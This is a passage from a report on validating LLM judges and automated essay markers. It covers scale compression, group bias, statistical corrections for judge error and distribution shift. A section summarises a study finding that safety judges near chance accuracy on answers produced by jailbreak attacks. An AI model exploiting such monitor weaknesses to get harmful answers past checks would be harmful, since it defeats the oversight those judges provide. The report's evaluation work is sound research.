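All three models gave marks closer to the middle than the examiners did. On average, they scored several marks lower than the examiner on essays the examiner had given 75, and several marks higher on essays given 50. Neither telling the models the expected distribution of marks nor combining the models fixed this.

Some of this pattern would appear even with a faultless evaluator. An essay that received 75 is more likely to have had a generous examiner than a harsh one, so another examiner would also tend to give it a lower mark. True scores, which exclude this luck, also have a smaller spread than one examiner's marks. If two examiners' marks correlate at 0.6, the spread of true scores is only about 77% as large, because the square root of 0.6 is 0.77. OpRaise found that the models' marks had between 47% and 82% of the human spread. The 82%, for Claude at Nottingham, is weak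 evidence of a fault, but luck could explain the 47%, for Gemini at Cambridge, only if examiners' marks correlated as weakly as 0.22. With two blind marks per essay, a board could separate luck from a fault in the evaluator by checking how far a second examiner's marks also move towards the middle.

New models have appeared since OpRaise ran its tests in the spring, but there seems to be no published retest on the same essays. *Close in Order, Off in Scale* (2026), from November, is the closest later evidence, and it found a similar pattern. It tested 18 models without giving them marked examples, and all of them compressed the scale. On average, the models gave 4.00 to essays that human raters scored 6, and 2.15 to essays that raters scored 1. The median model gave a matching extreme score to only 3% of the essays that raters had scored 5 or 6.

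Some models seem to grade more generously than others. Twelve of the 18 gave scores below the human average, and two versions of DeepSeek-V4 differed by about a third of a point. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026) reports on a paper that found the opposite tendency. A board that changes its model, even for a newer one from the same company, should expect to measure again how generous or harsh the model is.

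A board can correct some of these faults after marking. It can shift all the marks up or down to fix the average, and stretch them to restore the spread, although stretching enlarges the errors along with the real differences. Neither step will correct the order if the evaluator has ranked the essays wrongly.

### Length and style

The models in the OpRaise study gave higher marks to essays that were longer, used a wider range of words, had more complex sentences or linked ideas more explicitly. Most of these effects were small, and the effect of vocabulary range was the most consistent. Human marks were almost unrelated to any of these features, which suggests that the models rewarded style that the examiners did not.

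*Close in Order, Off in Scale* found that human raters favoured longer essays. Their average score rose from 1.88 for the shortest fifth of essays to 4.07 for the longest fifth, while the models' scores rose less. The models agreed best with the human raters on the essay questions where human scores depended least on length.

A plausible reason is that weak writers in short timed tests run out of things to say, while university students mostly write to a word limit. If so, length is a fair sign of quality in timed tests but nearly useless as one in university work. Either way, it isn't safe to assume that LLM judges generally overrate length. To test its own evaluator, a board can take scripts with the same human mark and check whether the evaluator gives the longer ones higher marks. If it does, the board has to decide whether the extra length contained anything the rubric rewards.

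### When experts disagree

An evaluator can get the average and spread of marks right but their order entirely wrong. If five essays deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20, and a marker returns those marks in reverse, the average and spread stay the same but the best essay gets the lowest mark. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and reports tests for this failure at Durham University.

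Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 mark answers, both separately and as a committee that averaged their marks. On 1,151 school and textbook questions, the committee's rank correlation with human marks was 0.85 when the models had no solution to mark against and 0.89 when they had one. On 771 university exam questions, marked without solutions, it was 0.70. Three of the models also scored 1,400 scientific plots, with rank correlations from 0.84 to 0.91. Older AI models, not students, wrote the answers to the questions, so the researchers treat those results as an upper limit on what to expect in practice.

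The results were different for essays. Five experienced markers graded 55 scripts, each containing five short essays on subjects such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Without marked examples, the committee was off by an average of 13.4 marks out of 100. When the researchers put five marked scripts in the prompt, the error fell to 3.2 marks, less than half of the 6.8 marks by which two human markers typically differed. But the committee could not tell the better scripts from the worse, as its rank correlation with the human average was 0.09 without the examples and 0.03 with them.

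The models' marks were compared with the average of five examiners' marks. These averages varied little between scripts because the examiners' differences largely cancelled out, which helps explain the low error. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that giving every script the same mark, near 66, would have produced an error of only 2.3 marks. The committee's error was larger than that, even though it appeared more accurate than human markers.

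The examiners couldn't rank the scripts consistently either. The rank correlation between examiners averaged 0.05. By a standard formula for combining markers, each script would need around 110 markers for their average to reach a reliability of 0.80, the level testers often want, or about 32 at the most favourable end of the study's uncertainty range. Perhaps the scripts were too similar in quality, or the examiners valued different things. In either case, the study had no dependable ranking to check an evaluator against, so it couldn't have shown that any evaluator ranked the scripts correctly. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that a department should find out whether its human markers agree before it asks whether a model can mark the task.

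If examiners disagree with each other, the remedy depends on why. Training and clearer criteria can fix carelessness or a vague rubric. Some disagreements remain even then, for example when one examiner values an original argument that another finds unsupported. A board could then have several examiners mark each script in the sample and accept any machine mark within their range. This allows for honest differences, but it is lenient, because an evaluator that always gives middling marks will fall inside most ranges. The board would also need to check whether the evaluator ranks the scripts in a similar order to the examiners.

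Comparing scripts may be easier than marking them. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon describe comparative judgement, in which a judge reads two pieces of writing and picks the better one. They report that two people make the same choice about 85% of the time, and that their AI judges agree with people 82–83% of the time. In many of the large disagreements, a person had pressed the wrong button or been misled by poor handwriting. Their company sells this service to schools. The figures also depend on how many of the pairs are close calls, since choosing between a very good essay and a very bad one is easy. Still, the method avoids the compressed scale, because the judge never has to decide between a 6 and a 4.

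Contested scripts are the hardest to learn from, but dropping them from the sample would be a mistake because it could hide differences in how the evaluator and human judges score. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026), a study of French exams, found that automated systems outperformed human raters on every measure. But on essays where the raters agreed only weakly, the systems still relied on linguistic features, while the raters seemed to draw on other information as well.

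A second model cannot replace a second examiner either. In the OpRaise study, the three models' marks agreed more closely with each other than with people's marks, with a kappa above 0.74 for each pair of models, and each model repeated its own marks almost perfectly. In the Durham study, all five models gave full marks to 13 wrong answers that the human markers had given zero. Supplying the correct solution cut these cases to two, but the number of correct answers that every model gave zero rose from nine to 12. When the researchers supplied a deliberately wrong solution, the committee's average error rose to 32% of the available marks, from 13% with no solution. A misprint in an answer key could therefore affect every script, and agreement between the models would not reveal it.

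When a question has one right answer, disagreement between models is a useful warning of marking error. On the school and textbook questions, having people check the fifth of answers on which the models differed most would have caught 59% of the total marking error. The link between disagreement and error was much weaker on exam questions, close to zero on plots, and slightly negative on essays.

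### Differences between groups of candidates

An evaluator can agree well with human judges overall and still be unfair to one group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 8,000 qualified candidates in the example exam trained abroad and received 600 of the 1,200 wrongful fails. Then 30% of qualified candidates who trained abroad fail, compared with 10% of the other qualified candidates, but the overall measures are the same as if both groups had failed at the same rate.

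Johnson and Zhang, whose 2024 work Williamson describes, demonstrated two simple checks for marks on a scale. The first compares the average gap between machine and human marks across groups. The board has a problem if the evaluator is half a mark harsher than examiners with only one group. If it is equally harsh with everyone, it may need adjusting, but it isn't favouring anyone. The second check compares candidates from different groups who have the same true score. The education magazine Tes quotes their finding that one scoring algorithm "appeared to be treating different race/ethnicity groups differently".

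The second check uses true scores because matching on a single human mark can make an accurate evaluator look biased. Suppose one group writes better on average than another, and an essay from each has a human mark of 3 out of 5. The essay from the stronger group is more likely to be a good one marked by a harsh examiner. An accurate evaluator would therefore tend to score it higher than the other essay, even though their human marks are the same.

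In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) fine-tuned an open model on 480 essays and had it score 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 first languages. Accuracy was steady across eight essay questions the model had not seen in training. But within every proficiency band, the model consistently gave higher scores to speakers of European languages than to speakers of East Asian languages, and the make-up of the training essays did not explain the gap. Some of the gap may reflect real differences between writers within a band, or noise in the marks that placed them there. It is too consistent to ignore, though, and an exam board with many candidates from both groups should repeat the test with double-marked essays and finer matching on proficiency.

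Findings vary between exams. *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* found no bias by first language, gender or task in its main set of French essays, on which human raters agreed well.

Small groups need more scripts than a simple random sample provides. A sample of 500 from the example exam would include about 100 qualified candidates who trained abroad, enough to estimate a 30% rate of wrongful fails to within nine percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of candidates would contribute five scripts, too few for the board to conclude anything. The board can have examiners mark extra scripts from such groups, as long as it allows for them when it estimates results for the whole exam.

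These comparisons cannot detect a prejudice that the examiners share with the evaluator. If both mark down a dialect equally, their scores will agree and the group gap will be zero. Removing names and other personal details from scripts before marking helps with some prejudices, but it doesn't hide a dialect, which is part of the writing. To detect prejudice against a dialect, the board needs an independent standard, such as a panel that knows the dialect.

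The board also has to decide what equal treatment means. Suppose the example exam's evaluator is equally accurate for two groups, but 20% of the first group should fail and only 5% of the second. As calculated earlier, a fail is correct 60% of the time in the first group and 24% of the time in the second. To make fails equally trustworthy in both groups, the evaluator would generally need different error rates for each. For a licensing exam, equal specificity seems the better aim, because it gives a qualified candidate the same risk of a wrongful fail in either group.

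## Estimating and correcting errors from a human-marked sample

Institutions often need an accurate overall rate as well as individual results. A licensing board wants to know what share of its candidates should fail, and an AI developer wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers. The rate calculated from the evaluator's own decisions can be very inaccurate. In the example exam, the evaluator fails 30% of candidates when only 20% should fail. A few hundred scripts that examiners have marked blind are enough to correct this figure for all 10,000 candidates.

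### Working back from the error rates

Rogan and Gladen published the best-known correction in 1978, as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, derive it in a few lines. As before, let *p* be the share of candidates who should fail, and let *r* be the share the evaluator fails. The evaluator's fails are a mixture of unqualified candidates it caught and qualified candidates it failed by mistake, so

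*r* = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*).

In the example exam, this is 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. The board knows *r*, and the human-marked sample supplies the sensitivity and specificity, which leaves *p* as the only unknown. Solving for it gives

*p* = (*r* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With the exam's figures, *p* is (0.30 + 0.85 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.85 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.75, or 20%.

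The denominator, called Youden's index, measures how much the reported rate changes when the true rate changes. At an index of 0.75, a fall in the true fail rate from 20% to 5% would appear as a fall from 30% to about 19%, so the raw figures would understate the improvement by a quarter. If an evaluator fails qualified and unqualified candidates at the same rate, the index is zero and no correction is possible.

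The same formula can correct an estimate of the share of harmful answers. *SARSteer* (2025), which presents a method for making audio language models refuse dangerous requests, includes a blind human check of its LLM judge on 500 answers. People labelled 186 of them unsafe. The judge flagged 183 of those, but also 43 of the 314 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its specificity 86.3%. If the judge flagged 20% of another large set of answers, with the same error rates, the corrected share of unsafe answers would be 7.4%.

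Rare harms are much harder to measure this way. If 1% of answers were unsafe, this judge would flag 14.5%, nearly all of them wrongly. The developer could subtract the false alarms, but 314 safe answers are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. The corrected figure would have a 95% margin of about ±4.4 points, so the developer couldn't distinguish a model that gives 1% unsafe answers from one that gives 5%. A similar problem arises in Edwards and colleagues' example, in which 12 of 225 pregnant women tested positive for HIV. The correction lowers the estimate from 5.3% to 2.4%, but the standard error is 3.7 points, mostly because the specificity estimate came from only 32 uninfected people.

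### Adding the average difference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a newer method, prediction-powered inference, for scientists who have many machine predictions and few real measurements (*Prediction-Powered Inference*, 2023). It doesn't use sensitivity or specificity. For averages, it is the calculation that survey statisticians call the difference estimator.

Suppose the board draws 400 scripts at random and has examiners mark them blind, without error. The examiners fail 84 of them, or 21%. The evaluator has failed 128 of the same scripts, or 32%, of which 76 deserved it. The calculation has three steps:

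1. Take the evaluator's fail rate over all 10,000 scripts, which is 30%.
2. In the sample, subtract the evaluator's fail rate from the examiners'. This gives 21 − 32 = −11 percentage points.
3. Add the two figures, which gives 19%.

Because the board chose the scripts at random, the average difference in the sample is a fair estimate of the average difference across all scripts. This is true whatever causes the evaluator's errors, and even if no one understands how the evaluator works.

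*PPI++* (2023) improves on this by deciding how much to rely on the evaluator. It starts from the examiners' fail rate and uses the evaluator only to correct for luck in the draw:

estimate = human rate in sample + *w* × (evaluator's rate overall − evaluator's rate in sample).

The evaluator fails 32% of the sample but 30% of all scripts, so the sample probably contains slightly too many weak candidates. A weight *w* of 1 subtracts the full two-point difference and gives 19%, as in the basic method, while a weight of 0 ignores the evaluator and gives 21%. The weight that gives the smallest margin depends on how closely the evaluator's verdicts match the examiners'. In this exam it is about 0.55, which gives 21 − (0.55 × 2) = 19.9%.

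### Comparing the margins

An estimate from a single sample can be accurate by chance, so the board should compare how much each method's estimates would vary from sample to sample. The variances below use the exam's true error rates, and each margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance.

| Method | Estimate from this sample | Variance | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | 18.3% | 0.000571 | ±4.7 |
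| Human marks alone | 21.0% | 0.000400 | ±3.9 |
| Basic prediction-powered inference | 19.0% | 0.000346 | ±3.6 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 19.9% | 0.000235 | ±3.0 |

Counting a fail as 1 and a pass as 0, the examiners' verdicts have a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the fail rate estimated from their 400 verdicts alone has a variance of 0.16 / 400 = 0.0004. The basic method uses the examiner's verdict minus the evaluator's. This difference is −1 for the 12% of candidates the evaluator wrongly failed, +1 for the 2% it wrongly passed and 0 for everyone else, so its variance is 0.14 − 0.10² = 0.13. The evaluator's verdicts on the 10,000 scripts have a variance of 0.21, so the basic method's total variance is 0.13 / 400 + 0.21 / 10,000. The tuned method's variance is 0.0004 × (1 − 0.43 × 10,000 / 10,400), where 0.43 is the squared correlation between the examiners' and the evaluator's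 verdicts.

For Rogan–Gladen, a random sample of 400 contains about 80 candidates who should fail and 320 who should pass, so the variance is

[0.21 / 10,000 + 0.8² × 0.85 × 0.15 / 320 + 0.2² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 80] / 0.75².

(These formulas treat the candidates as a sample from a larger population. If the board only cares about this sitting, all the margins are slightly smaller.)

The Rogan–Gladen correction does worse here than ignoring the evaluator. It uses the 400 scripts only to learn the evaluator's error rates, disregards how many of them the examiners failed, and magnifies the remaining uncertainty by dividing by 0.75. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the tuned method is at least as precise as the basic one, and the basic one is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect judge that is better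 than chance.

Chen and colleagues also tried the methods on real votes about which of two chatbots gave the better answer, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The human sample was a tenth of the votes, or 41 to 49 for each pair of chatbots. The 90% intervals for a chatbot's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide with Rogan–Gladen, too wide to be of practical use, and 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method. By a rough calculation, the human sample alone would have given an interval about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have saved no human work. Both judges were poor, with a Youden's index between 0.14 and 0.46.

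With small samples, tuning can give a slightly worse estimate than using human labels alone, although *PPI++* describes it as essentially never worse. The board has to estimate the best weight from the same few scripts, and errors in the weight add to the uncertainty. *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that a weakly correlated evaluator helps only above some minimum number of human labels, and that an uncorrelated one always makes the estimate slightly worse.

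All these margins also depend on assumptions about the sample. Prediction-powered inference requires the scripts to be drawn at random from the cases the total describes. The scripts must also be new to the evaluator, as *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses. If the developers trained the evaluator or refined its prompt on the same 400 scripts, it will make fewer errors on them than on other scripts, and the correction will be too small. Finally, every method treats the human marks as correct. If examiners fail 23% of candidates where an expert panel would fail 20%, marking more scripts will bring the corrected figure closer to 23%, not 20%.

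### How many human marks an evaluator saves

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for planning a sample. Using the evaluator reduces the number of human marks needed by a fraction roughly equal to the square of the correlation between its marks and the human marks. The table applies the paper's full formula to the example exam and shows how many scripts examiners must mark to reach the margin of ±3.9 points that 400 human marks would give on their own.

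| Sensitivity and specificity | Agreement with examiners | Squared correlation | Human marks needed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both 70% | 70% | 0.11 | 359 |
| 90% and 85% (the example exam) | 86% | 0.43 | 233 |
| Both 95% | 95% | 0.73 | 111 |
| Both 99% | 99% | 0.94 | 26 |

A mediocre evaluator saves very few human marks, but the one in the example exam saves 167 of 400. Greater precision still requires many more marks. A margin of ±2 points takes 1,537 human marks without the evaluator and 935 with it.

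The last row is too optimistic to rely on. An evaluator that errs on 1% of scripts will most likely make no errors in a sample of 26, but one that errs on 5% also has about a one in four chance of making none. The board would therefore need a larger sample to establish that its evaluator is accurate enough for a small one to suffice. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, sets a minimum of 15 human labels for software that applies these corrections, but 15 is far too few for a useful estimate of a fail rate. Arawjo's simulations also suggest that an LLM judge is worth using when the squared correlation is about 0.4 or higher and is too poor below 0.2, so the exam's evaluator only just qualifies.

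High agreement with examiners doesn't guarantee that an evaluator will reduce the number of scripts they need to mark. Suppose 5% of candidates should fail and an evaluator fails 5% at random. It agrees with the examiners on 90.5% of scripts and its fail rate is exactly right, but its verdicts contain no information about who is qualified, so the examiners need to mark just as many scripts. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that an evaluator can be this useless at any level of agreement below 100%.

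They also prove that no unbiased correction can reduce the human labels needed by more than half if a judge's verdicts are right no more often than the tested model's answers. This limit matters for testing new AI models. In their experiments, the savings from right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded half only when strong models judged a much weaker one. The models they tested are now old, but the theorem applies to any judge that meets the accuracy condition. It doesn't apply when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example when the judge has an answer key.

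Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, examined when a judge with the Rogan–Gladen correction beats human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes about chatbots did, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini did. The first result is partly due to their choice of correction, since judges could have been less accurate and still beaten human labels with the tuned method.

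A board can save more by choosing which scripts examiners mark. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of cases where the human rating is hard to predict from the judge's. In the example exam, 40% of the evaluator's fails are wrong but only 3% of its passes are, so examiners learn more from reading fails. If the board randomly picks 223 of its 400 scripts from the fails and 177 from the passes, the margin drops from ±3.0 to about ±2.6 points. It must then weight the results by adding 30% of the fail rate examiners find among the evaluator's fails to 70% of the rate they find among its passes.

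### When the error rates change

Suppose the evaluator's specificity falls to 75% at the next sitting, perhaps because new questions invite kinds of good answers it hasn't graded before, while the true fail rate stays at 20%. The evaluator now fails 0.18 + 0.25 × 0.80 = 38% of candidates. Using last year's error rates, the board estimates the true fail rate as (0.38 − 0.15) / 0.75 = 31% and wrongly concludes that the share of unqualified candidates has risen by about half.

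The margin of error doesn't account for this because it covers only sampling error, so the true figure lies outside even the range of 31% ± 4.7 points. Sometimes the formula gives an impossible answer, which at least makes the problem noticeable. If the evaluator had failed 12% of candidates, for example, the old error rates would give a true fail rate of −4%. But 31% is plausible, and only new human marks would show that it is wrong.

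Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen despite its wide margins because it tolerates a change in the share of qualified candidates, as long as the evaluator's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose those rates have held, but the board's only human-marked sample comes from an earlier, stronger group in which 5% should have failed. Rogan–Gladen still gives 20% for the current group, while basic prediction-powered inference gives 16%, because the average difference between human and machine marks depends on that share. A board with only an old sample therefore has reason to use Rogan–Gladen, and one with a fresh random sample has reason to use the tuned method. The fresh sample is much safer, and the board should draw one at every sitting, because it can't confirm that the error rates have stayed the same without new human marks.

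Comparisons between groups can be wrong even when nothing has changed over time. In the earlier example, the evaluator's specificity was 70% for candidates who trained abroad and 90% for the others. Suppose that 20% of each group should fail and that sensitivity is 90% for both. The evaluator fails 42% of those who trained abroad and 26% of the rest, a false gap of 16 points. Correcting both figures with the overall specificity of 85% gives 36% and 15%, which widens the gap to 21 points. Correcting each figure with that group's own specificity gives 20% for both.

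Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same failure when comparing two language models on biology questions. Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction, using the same error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely below zero. The judge barely distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with a Youden's index of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Tuned prediction-powered inference, with human labels for each model's answers, correctly put Gemma ahead but exaggerated its lead to about 15 points, and its interval also excluded the true value.

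Fiedler recommends that anyone publishing such results state whether the figures are raw or corrected, how many human labels they rest on, whether those labels came from the same model's answers, and what sources of error the intervals include. They should also report the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with intervals. If sensitivity and specificity are poor, or differ between the models, they should make a weaker claim instead of looking for a correction that supports the stronger one.

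The correction is needed even when the judge agrees well with people. Arawjo found that, for several common measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of a false positive from uncorrected judge scores was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that an accurate judge's scores contain little random noise, so even a small bias towards one group looks statistically significant.

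### Totals and individual results

After the board corrects its fail rate to 20%, the same 3,000 people still have fail letters, and 1,200 of those letters are still wrong. The correction shows that the evaluator issued about 1,000 too many fails, but not which ones. That figure is also lower than the number of wrongful fails, because it is the 1,200 wrongful fails minus the 200 wrongful passes.

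Changing results to match the total can increase the number of errors. Suppose the board picks 1,000 of the 3,000 failed candidates at random and passes them. On average, 400 of them deserved to pass and 600 didn't. The fail rate is now exactly 20%, but there are 800 wrongful fails and 800 wrongful passes, so total errors have risen from 1,400 to 1,600. If the evaluator gives numerical scores, lowering the pass mark will probably do better than choosing at random, but only to the extent that the failed candidates who deserved to pass scored closest to the pass mark. A deserving candidate whose score was far too low would still fail.

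In a random sample of 400 candidates, the examiners will find about 48 wrongful fails and 8 wrongful passes, which the board can correct. These are 4% of the evaluator's errors, and the candidates who benefit were included by chance. For everyone else, the sample mainly helps the board decide what to do next. The evaluator will have failed about 120 of the sampled candidates, and the examiners will confirm about 72 of those fails, or 60%, give or take nine points. That rate is low enough to justify having people re-mark every fail before the board releases the results.

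A corrected total may be enough for an AI developer comparing two models, because no one is harmed when the judge mislabels a particular test answer. But if the developer used the same judge to block harmful answers before users saw them, those errors would affect users. *SARSteer*'s judge would let through about three in every 186 unsafe answers and block 43 in every 314 safe ones, even if the developer knew the overall rate of harmful answers exactly.

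## Testing on cases unlike those used in validation

A blind sample from the new sitting would show that specificity had dropped to 75%, but only after the evaluator had marked everyone's scripts. A board would rather find the weakness beforehand, by testing the evaluator on cases that differ from the validation cases in the ways next year's might. The board first has to work out what kind of difference to expect, because a remedy for one kind can be useless against another.

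### Three kinds of shift

*Robustness, Evaluation and Adaptation of Machine Learning Models in the Wild* (a 2023 thesis) distinguishes three kinds of distribution shift according to which probability changes. When a system grades scripts, these probabilities involve the scripts and the verdicts they deserve.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of scripts, P(*x*), that leaves the correct verdict on each script unchanged. It happens if more candidates who trained abroad take the licensing exam. The evaluator makes the same mistakes on each kind of script, but its overall error rate changes because some kinds have become more common.

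In label shift, the share of candidates who should fail, P(*y*), changes, but those who should fail still write the same sorts of scripts as before, and so do those who should pass. An unusually weak year group would be an example. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) gives a medical example, in which a model trained when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia underestimates the disease once it becomes common. The Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid under this kind of shift.

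In concept shift, the same script comes to deserve a different verdict, so P(*y* | *x*) changes. If a regulator lowers the safe dose of a drug in the spring, an answer that was correct last year is now dangerously wrong, but the evaluator may still give it full marks. The scripts may look the same as before, so the board will notice only if someone who knows the new rule marks some of them. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites research that found concept shift to be the main cause of lost accuracy across a wide range of real examples.

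Several kinds of shift can occur together. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) warns that methods designed for label shift alone may not work when the mix of cases also changes.

### Reweighting old errors

If only the mix has changed, the board can predict the new error rate from old results. It gives each old script a weight, which is how common that kind of script is now divided by how common it was before:

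*w*(*x*) = P_new(*x*) / P_old(*x*).

Then, as *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) sets out,

average error on new cases = average over old cases of [*w*(*x*) × error on *x*].

In the earlier example, a quarter of qualified candidates had trained abroad. The evaluator wrongly failed 30% of them and 10% of the rest. If their share grows to half, each of their scripts gets a weight of 0.50 / 0.25 = 2, and each of the remaining qualified candidates' scripts gets 0.50 / 0.75 = 2/3. The predicted rate of wrongful fails is (0.25 × 2 × 30%) + (0.75 × 2/3 × 10%) = 20%, up from 15%.

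Large weights make the estimated error rate unreliable. If a group made up 1% of last year's candidates and makes up 20% of this year's, each of its scripts from last year counts 20 times. A sample of 500 of last year's scripts would contain about five from that group, and one more error among those five would raise the estimate by four percentage points.

The formula fails for a kind of script that is absent from the old data, because the weight would require dividing by zero and there is no old error to multiply by it. Suppose that 10% of the new scripts use a method no earlier candidate used, and that the evaluator still errs on 14% of the rest. Its overall error rate could be anywhere from 12.6%, if it marks all the unfamiliar scripts correctly, to 22.6%, if it gets them all wrong, and more of the old data would not narrow this range.

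The prediction can also fail when the categories look familiar. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, the research paper on the OpRaise study, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) tested whether the range of grades explains why the models did worse at Manchester Metropolitan than at Cambridge. They calculated that giving the two universities the same mix of grades would narrow the 3.1-mark gap between their average errors by only 0.4 marks, or 12%. Among essays that examiners had placed in the 60s, the average error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Metropolitan and 2.4 at Cambridge. The rest of the gap could come from the essays or from the examiners' standards, which the study can't separate because neither university's examiners marked the other's essays.

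### "A Coin Flip for Safety"

LLM judges that look for harmful answers are routinely used on answers very different from those used to validate them. Developers usually validate them on ordinary harmful and harmless answers, where they agree closely with people. Researchers then use the judges to measure how well models withstand attacks, which try to make a model comply with a dangerous request. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested four of these judges: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The researchers took 100 requests from a standard test set, put them to four open models using several attacks, and compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 6,642 of the answers.

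The judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the answer and the topic of the request. To compare accuracy across attacks and models, the researchers used 2,746 answers. Half the answers for each pairing of attack and model were harmful, so guessing would score 50%, and many results were close to that. The HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to undisguised requests and 58% of a larger Gemma model's.

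Changing the threshold for calling an answer harmful would not have helped much. AUROC is the probability that a judge scores a random harmful answer above a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On Llama's answers, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack.

How the researchers chose the answers partly explains this. To save labelling time, they ran every answer through another judge, StrongREJECT, and had people label only those it flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and kept harmless answers that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged. It also removed any harmful answers that StrongREJECT missed. If StrongREJECT flagged a tenth of all answers, a judge that was right on 55% of those and 99% of the rest would be right on about 95% overall. This study would measure that judge's accuracy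 as 55%, which is close to chance.

The study therefore shows a serious problem for research on attacks, not that safety judges are near chance on ordinary traffic. The problem arises because attack research counts flagged answers as successes. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after the researchers accounted for false alarms.

Different definitions of harm may also explain some of the disagreement. The human labellers counted an answer as harmful if it partly complied, even with heavy caveats or instructions that would not have worked. A judge built to a narrower definition would lose accuracy for that reason alone. The judges and models are now old, so anyone using a newer judge would have to repeat the test.

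Some of the paper's figures contradict each other. It gives the number of labels as both 6,642 and 6,442, though its two batches of 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. It mentions four attacks but lists five, counting the undisguised requests. More seriously, it describes 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but the counts imply the reverse.

The counts are probably right because, according to the paper, the number of answers fell with each step up the rating scale, from 1 (least harmful) to 5 (most harmful). Ratings of 1 and 2 count as harmless, so at least 40% of the answers must have been harmless, and 78% cannot have been harmful. If the counts are right, StrongREJECT was wrong about 78% of the answers it flagged.

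### New questions, unfamiliar writers and AI-written essays

Exam evaluators can score answers to new questions well if the task stays similar. The quadratic weighted kappa of Gayed's model stayed between 0.68 and 0.73 on the eight new questions, and was no higher on those close in theme to the training questions. However, all eight asked for the same sort of short argument, and the same rubric applied throughout. *Activations as Features* (2025) reports that essay-scoring models often fail to generalize from one question to another, so a board can't assume that its own evaluator will do as well.

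New marking criteria are harder because they bring concept shift by design. The same essay can deserve a high level for evidence and a low one for considering other views. In *When Rubrics Change*, Kumar, Wittawatolarn and colleagues (2026) used 500 school essays that people had marked on six criteria, each with five levels. They trained a small Llama model on some of the criteria and tested it on others. It gave the right level 40% of the time when the essays were also new, and 47% when its training had included those essays marked on the other criteria. GPT-5 reached 53% without training on the essays. Newer models may do better, but a board that rewrites its rubric should treat its old validation results as out of date.

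That steady accuracy hid the gap between first languages described earlier. Among the essays that human raters placed in the lowest band, Gayed's model gave a higher band to 52% of those by speakers of European languages and 34% of those by speakers of East Asian languages. The evaluator's pass rate could therefore change with the mix of first languages at an exam, even if the quality of the writing stays the same.

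In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) rewrote the same answers in different styles to rule out real differences between writers. They told two open models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to ignore style and mark only the content. Llama 3.3 still took 1.35 marks out of 10 off essays for non-native phrasing and 1.90 for informal language, while Qwen 2.5 took off 0.90 and 1.20. The penalties were small or absent in mathematics and programming.

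That test used only 20 original essays, and both models are now old. The researchers also didn't have people mark the rewritten versions blind. Rephrasing an essay can make its argument less clear, so human examiners might have taken off some marks too. A board that runs this kind of test should have examiners mark both versions.

AI-written essays can have polished language without the depth of content that usually accompanies it in human writing. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten language models write 2,000 essays for the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions. Human raters, who didn't know that AI had written the essays, gave GPT-4o's an average of 4.67 out of 6, while ETS's scoring engine, e-rater, gave them 5.32. For the weakest model, an early version of Llama, the averages were 1.82 and 4.04.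 Zhong and colleagues explain that e-rater's features work for human essays but don't capture the shallow content of AI essays with nearly faultless language.

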